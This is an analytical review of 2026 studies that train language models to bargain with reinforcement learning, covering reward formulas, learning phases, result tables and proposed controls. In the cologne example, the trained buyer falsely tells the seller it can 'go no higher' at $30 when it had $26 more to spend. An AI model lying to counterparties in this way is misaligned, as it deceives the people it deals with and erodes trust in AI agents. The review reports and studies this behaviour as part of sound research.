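Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, report one of the largest gains from outcome training. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, a mid-sized open-weight model, to bargain as a buyer for the Amazon products in Xia and colleagues' benchmark. An untrained copy of the model played the seller. The buyer had access to its budget and the list price but not the seller's cost, and each side could send up to six messages.

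Every message had three parts. The buyer planned in a private "Thought", spoke to the seller in "Talk" and made its formal move, such as an offer of $30, in "Action". The software intercepted any move that would have had the seller sell below cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from that mistake the way the buyers in Xia and colleagues' experiment probably did.

If a deal closes at price P, a buyer with budget B facing a seller with cost C earns the reward

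R = (B − P) / |B − C|

When a worthwhile deal exists, this is the buyer's share of the surplus. For one bottle of cologne, the buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24, so the gains from trade were $32.76. A buyer who pays $30 saves $26 and scores 26/32.76 = 0.79. A buyer who pays $56 scores 0, the same as with no deal.

If the buyer breaks the message format or offers more than its budget, the negotiation ends and the buyer scores −1. If the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, the buyer loses at least the difference on any deal. The formula then gives a score of −1 or less, which the researchers clip to −1. The buyer's best option in that case is to walk away, which scores 0.

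The training method, group-relative policy optimisation, repeats a simple cycle:

1. The buyer negotiates for 64 products, eight times each. Its output is partly random, so the eight attempts differ.
2. A program calculates each attempt's reward and compares it with the average for the same product.
3. An update to the weights makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely.

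Suppose a buyer makes eight attempts at negotiating for a product. Seven earn a reward of 0.2, and one, which opened with a lower offer, earns 0.8. The average is 0.275, so the update strongly favours the low opening and slightly discourages the other seven attempts. It also favours everything else the buyer wrote in the successful attempt, including remarks that made no difference. Over thousands of negotiations, the effects of rewarding irrelevant remarks tend to cancel out, so nobody has to tell the buyer which message helped.

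### Four phases of learning

Before training, the buyer usually opened close to its budget. During the first 12 updates, it learned to open much lower, and its surplus share rose. Between updates 12 and 20, its opening offers dropped too far, conversations grew longer, and the deal rate fell to its lowest level. From update 20 to 30, the buyer opened slightly higher and more sellers agreed. From update 30 to 60, it lowered its opening offers again, but this time the deal rate held at about 90%.

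Liu and colleagues credit the last phase to persuasion, since the buyer could now make aggressive offers without losing the deal. But the buyer may just have learned which series of prices this seller would accept. An experimenter could distinguish the two by keeping the trained buyer's prices and replacing its messages with plain ones, but the researchers did not try this.

Persuasion seems to have played only a modest role in the cologne negotiations. The list price was $70. The untrained buyer opened at $50, and when the seller asked for $60, it offered $56, said this was its maximum and paid it. The trained buyer opened at $10, saying it was on a tight budget. The seller replied that it couldn't go below $30, so a single low offer had already brought it down $40 from the list price. The seller then refused $25 and asked for $35, but accepted $30 when the buyer said it could "go no higher".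 The buyer could have spent $26 more, so its attempt at persuasion included a false statement about its limit.

### What the reasoning mode added

Liu and colleagues tested the buyer on 128 products it had not seen in training, with four negotiations for each. The buyer earned an average reward of 0.766, up from 0.013 before training. GPT-5.4, the best of the untrained buyers, earned 0.402 with high reasoning and 0.354 with its reasoning mode off.

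The second GPT-5.4 figure also reflects reasoning, because every buyer received the same prompt, which required a Thought before each message, and a buyer that broke the format scored −1. The "off" results below therefore come from chain-of-thought prompting alone, and the "on" results come from chain-of-thought prompting plus a reasoning mode.

| Buyer | Reward, off → on | Deal rate, off → on | Surplus share in deals, off → on |
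|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.354 → 0.402 | 84.4% → 91.8% | 0.43 → 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.261 → 0.324 | 85.9% → 91.8% | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.286 → 0.234 | 78.1% → 77.5% | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.063 → 0.117 | 58.4% → 67.0% | 0.13 → 0.17 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.218 → −0.007 | 52.9% → 66.8% | 0.05 → 0.09 |

The reasoning mode helped four of the five models, mostly by getting them to close more deals and stay within budget. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 got almost the same share of the surplus in completed deals with or without reasoning. This matches Hakimov and colleagues' finding that reasoning did more to prevent deals from failing than to improve their terms. With reasoning, gpt-oss-120b's reward fell and GPT-5.4's rose, but each change is only about 1.5 standard errors and could be chance.

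The trained buyer closed 92.0% of its deals, about as many as GPT-5.4 with reasoning, but its surplus share in those deals was 0.84. Longer reasoning is unlikely to explain that share, because during training each of its messages was limited to 300 tokens, including the scratchpad. In the test, every model could use up to 4,000 tokens.

Better rule-following explains some of the improvement. The untrained buyer exceeded its budget in about 10% of negotiations. With its deal rate of 73% and surplus share of 0.24, it would have earned about 0.18 instead of 0.013 if it had lost nothing to penalties or bad deals. Better prices and more deals account for the rest of the improvement, nearly 0.6 points.

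### When a larger claim costs the pair

The seller used in training was weak, so Liu and colleagues also ran the test with GPT-5.4 as the seller. The trained buyer's reward fell to 0.408 and the GPT-5.4 buyer's to 0.182. Both lost about half their original reward, which is decent evidence that the trained buyer had learned more than the quirks of one opponent.

However, it closed only 75.0% of these negotiations, compared with 91.4% for GPT-5.4. The paper's figures for surplus share in completed deals can't be used to work out how the two sides split the gains, because they repeat the rewards. But the deal rate and the reward are enough to estimate each side's gain, if the possible gains in each negotiation count as 1. The seller's gain is the part of the gains from completed deals that the buyer didn't get.

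| Buyer facing a GPT-5.4 seller | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Lost through failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Trained Qwen3 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

When the trained buyer replaces GPT-5.4, the buyer's owner gains about 0.23 and the seller loses 0.39, so their combined gain falls by about 0.16. The reward doesn't include the seller's gain, so training didn't penalize the buyer for reducing it. Leaving it out is reasonable for an agent that represents a buyer, but it means that a higher reward isn't evidence of a more efficient negotiation.

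A tough buyer can also close deals that another buyer would lose. When the researchers told the original Qwen3 seller to be stubborn and refuse almost everything, the trained buyer closed 40% of the negotiations and GPT-5.4 closed 7%. The trained buyer earned only 0.117 against this seller, and GPT-5.4 earned almost nothing. Against a seller that begged for a better price, the trained buyer earned 0.695 and GPT-5.4 earned 0.380.

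### Five models with the same expert advice

Liu and colleagues instructed the buyer to spend as little as possible but gave no advice on how. In their prompt's one example, a buyer offered $10 for an item listed at $15, a timid opening compared with $10 for a $70 cologne. Better advice might have helped the untrained models.

Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament in which models did get such advice. The models were prompted to open aggressively, make smaller and smaller concessions, and calculate their profit before every formal move. Five models from 2025 played all 25 pairings over 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The results below come from the listings where a worthwhile deal existed.

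| Model | Surplus share as buyer / seller | Deal rate as buyer / seller | Seller's opening price, as a multiple of its cost | Buyer's concession per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% / 77% | 98% / 96% | 3.04 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% / 73% | 97% / 92% | 2.06 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% / 58% | 94% / 95% | 2.07 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% / 50% | 94% / 92% | 1.97 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% / 58% | 86% / 95% | 2.14 | 0.67 |

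The last column gives the fraction of its remaining room that a buyer gives up each round. A buyer with a limit of 100 that has offered 60 has 40 left. At o3's average rate, its next offer would be about 79, and at Gemini 2.5 Flash's, about 87. Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got the smallest share, yet it also closed the fewest deals.

As a seller, o3 opened at three times its cost and then lowered its price faster than any other model. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened at only twice its cost and conceded slowly, and it did nearly as well, though it closed fewer deals. A high opening price is therefore not the only way to get a large share. The five models differ in many ways, so these patterns can't show that any one tactic caused the results.

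Bergemann and colleagues interpret o3's behavior as a seller as price discrimination, in which a seller uses successive offers to discover what each buyer will pay. o3 took 88% of the surplus from Flash but 68% from a copy of itself. A seller that followed a fixed schedule of offers would also earn more from buyers who give in early, so the difference doesn't prove that o3 was adapting.

o3 was hard on weaker opponents in another way too. In the listings with no mutually acceptable price, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss 11.5% of the time and Flash did so 9.5% of the time, although their prompts required them to check for exactly this.

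Even with the same advice to open aggressively, most sellers opened at about twice their cost, while one opened at three times its cost. The choice of model mattered, as it did in Project Deal, but how much the advice helped is unknown.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning pull apart

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They first used supervised training to teach the models to imitate selected negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then used reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, again with eight attempts per scenario. The table shows each model's results against GPT-4.1 before this training, after imitation, and after reinforcement learning. The last column is the deal rate times the surplus share, which approximates the share of all possible gains that the model captured.

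| Model and role | Deal rate | Surplus share in deals | Share of all possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70% → 86% → 70% | 22% → 41% → 20% | 16% → 35% → 14% |
| 8B seller | 80% → 70% → 78% | 33% → 61% → 32% | 26% → 43% → 25% |
| 14B buyer | 97% → 72% → 96% | 23% → 45% → 22% | 23% → 32% → 21% |
| 14B seller | 97% → 49% → 99% | 39% → 58% → 40% | 38% → 29% → 40% |

Imitation roughly doubled the surplus share in most rows, but it lowered the deal rate for every agent except the 8B buyer, which had been too weak to close many deals. DeepSeek-R1's transcripts contain examples of holding out and walking away, and the models copied them. A copied refusal may work less well against GPT-4.1 than it did against another copy of R1. The clearest example is the 14B seller, which got much better prices but lost half of its deals and ended up with less overall.

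The models also gained surplus share against o3-mini, which neither training stage had used as an opponent. The gains were proportionally largest on cheap items. For the cheapest fifth, the 8B buyer's share against o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%. This suggests the models learned to scale their offers to the item, since memorised prices would not have carried over so well.

Reinforcement learning then reversed nearly all of these changes, which Bergemann and colleagues attribute to the reward. The model could earn up to half a point each for valid commands, commands that ran successfully, and consistent offers, and up to one point for its share of the surplus. It got zero for surplus whether it walked away or accepted a loss, so accepting an offer could never earn it less than walking away.

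That flaw explains well why the 8B seller began accepting losing deals more often again after reinforcement learning. Among listings where no deal made sense, the seller originally accepted a loss 4% of the time. Imitation training cut this to 0.5% or less, and reinforcement learning raised it to 4% against GPT-4.1 and 6.5% against o3-mini. Liu and colleagues' reward, by contrast, gives −1 for a losing deal and 0 for walking away.

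It explains the lost surplus share less well. The last column of the table approximates what the surplus part of the reward would average in worthwhile negotiations. Reinforcement learning raised that average for the 14B seller and lowered it for the other three agents. An agent that was successfully pursuing surplus would not have lost more than half of its gains, as the 8B buyer did. The other parts of the reward made up 1.5 of the 2.5 available points and may have outweighed the surplus part, for instance because a quick deal leaves fewer chances for a faulty command. Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for losing deals but did not train with one, so the cause remains unknown.

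### Choosing among several buyers

Outcome training can also teach an agent whom to bargain with. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model as a seller facing three buyers in separate private conversations. The seller could send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer, so it couldn't send three to everyone. All three buyers opened at 25% to 30% of the list price, whatever their budgets, so their opening offers didn't reveal which buyer had the largest budget.

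The seller's reward was its profit divided by the gap between the list price and its cost, up to a maximum of 1. Training raised the average reward from −0.151 to 0.580. GPT-5.1 earned 0.123 with high reasoning and 0.046 without it.

The trained seller stood out for its choice of buyer. It made 99.5% of its deals with the richest of the three buyers, compared with 38.2% for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning. GPT-5.1 contacted more buyers on average (2.94, against 2.47 for the trained seller) but failed to use what those conversations revealed.

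The trained seller used a simple winning tactic to sell a stroller caddy that cost it $18.75. It answered each buyer with the list price of $34.99 and waited to see who would raise their offer. One buyer went from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted. That buyer would have paid up to $38.37, while the others' limits were $25.83 and $17.64. The sale created gains from trade of $19.62, whereas a sale to the buyer with the next highest limit would have created only $7.08. The trained seller therefore increased the total gains by finding the right buyer, and it also kept a large part of them. It closed more deals than GPT-5.1, 82.8% against 68.0%.

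The trained seller's lead shrank in a second test, which had five buyers, nine messages, random budgets and no control over opening offers. The trained seller earned 0.540 and GPT-5.1 with high reasoning earned 0.400. The trained seller's score barely fell, while GPT-5.1's rose a lot because the task had become easier, with the richest buyer now making the highest opening offer 63.7% of the time. GPT-5.1 also closed 95.1% of these negotiations, compared with 70.7% for the trained seller.

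All of the buyers in this test were versions of the trained buyer from the earlier study, saved at three points in a single training run. They may therefore have differed less from one another than unrelated buyers would, though Liu and colleagues describe them as diverse.

### Did prompting leave ability unused?

Training raised a buyer's reward from 0.013 to 0.766 with the same model, prompt and scratchpad. Before training, therefore, that prompt produced a much lower reward than the model's architecture could reach. This does not establish that the untrained model could already bargain and only needed a better prompt.

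Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning in general can give a model new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes the view that it can only amplify existing ones, because a model gets a reward only for a solution it happens to produce. The paper argues instead that training can improve simple steps until the model can combine them into solutions it could not reach before. If a task takes five steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about 3% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes the task 59% of the time. Whether that is a new skill or an old one made reliable is partly a matter of definition.

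Much of what the trained buyer learned seems to be the use of abilities the model already had. Any language model can write a low offer such as "$10", and this one began opening with low offers within 12 updates. Xia and colleagues' fixed schedule of offers had already greatly improved buyers on the same products. The later phase, in which the buyer opened low and its deal rate was stable, took 30 more updates and is more likely to reflect a new ability.

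In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that training teaches negotiation skills rather than releasing ones the model already has. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including Deal or No Deal, second-hand sales and scheduling, and combined the results into one agent. It averaged 0.627 across the six, about the same as GPT-4.1 (0.625) and GPT-5.2 (0.613). Training on one task helped with others that had a similar structure, and training on one broad task with several issues helped with nearly all of the others. Training on a task whose structure was unlike the rest helped with none of them. If training released a general talent for negotiation, training on those isolated tasks should have helped with the others too. But the lack of transfer could also reflect differences between the tasks, since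 a habit such as opening low helps only when there is a price to negotiate.

Hua and colleagues also tested a reasoning format in which the agent infers what the other side wants, acts, and predicts the reply. The format helped only when the model was trained on it. A model trained on the whole reasoning trace did better in every environment than one trained on the actions alone. Skill at predicting the other side's next action was associated with better results, but skill at inferring its preferences was not. This is consistent with the finding that car sellers gained nothing from knowing the buyer's priorities.

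Training doesn't always help as much as it helped Liu and colleagues' buyer. Tabacof and Joglekar trained seller models of four sizes and tested them on contracts with several terms against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, neither of which was used in training. A closed deal scored between 0 and 1, and a failure scored −0.3. With the same learning rate for every size, the gains ranged from 0.001 for the smallest seller to 0.078 for the largest. The second smallest gained 0.023 at that rate but 0.089 at three times the rate, so a small gain may only mean that the training settings were wrong.

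The seller with 12 billion parameters scored 0.525 before training, slightly above Sonnet 5 (0.515) and GPT-5.6-Terra (0.504) in the same role. Beating a frontier model that has only a standard prompt is therefore less impressive than it sounds. The frontier models may have bargained well below their ability.

Another problem is that every opponent was a language model. A person selling a $70 cologne might stop replying after an offer of $10 instead of coming down to $30. One of Tabacof and Joglekar's smallest sellers gained mostly against GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from the same family as the buyers it had trained with. Only two of the eight trained sellers clearly improved in a used-car sale, a kind of deal that the training had left out.

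### Controls that would settle it

The fairest test of prompting would give it the same resources as training. Liu and colleagues trained their buyer through 60 updates of 512 negotiations each, about 30,700 in total. An experimenter could use the same number of negotiations, on the same 802 training products, to search for the best prompt for the untrained Qwen3, and then compare the two buyers on the same 128 test products. If the best prompt reached a reward of about 0.7, the untrained model already had the ability. If it reached only 0.3, the evidence that training taught the model a new skill would be much stronger, though a better prompt might still exist.

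It would be cheaper to put the discovered tactics in a prompt for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.1. One tactic takes only a sentence: "Quote every buyer the list price, then go back to whoever raises their offer most." Researchers should also test a fixed schedule of offers, starting at a fifth of the budget, against the same sellers. If the schedule does nearly as well as the trained buyer, neither reasoning nor persuasion accounts for much of the gain.

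To find out what the scratchpad contributes after training, researchers could train one buyer with it and one without it, using the same reward. Removing it from a trained buyer would be less informative, since that buyer has learned to depend on it. Each version would need several training runs, because a single run can turn out unusually well or badly.

The trained agents should then negotiate with people bargaining with their own money, and with models from families not used in training. Some of these opponents should play repeatedly, because a seller who has met the trained buyer a few times may learn to ignore the $10 opening offer and to doubt the buyer when it says it can go no higher.
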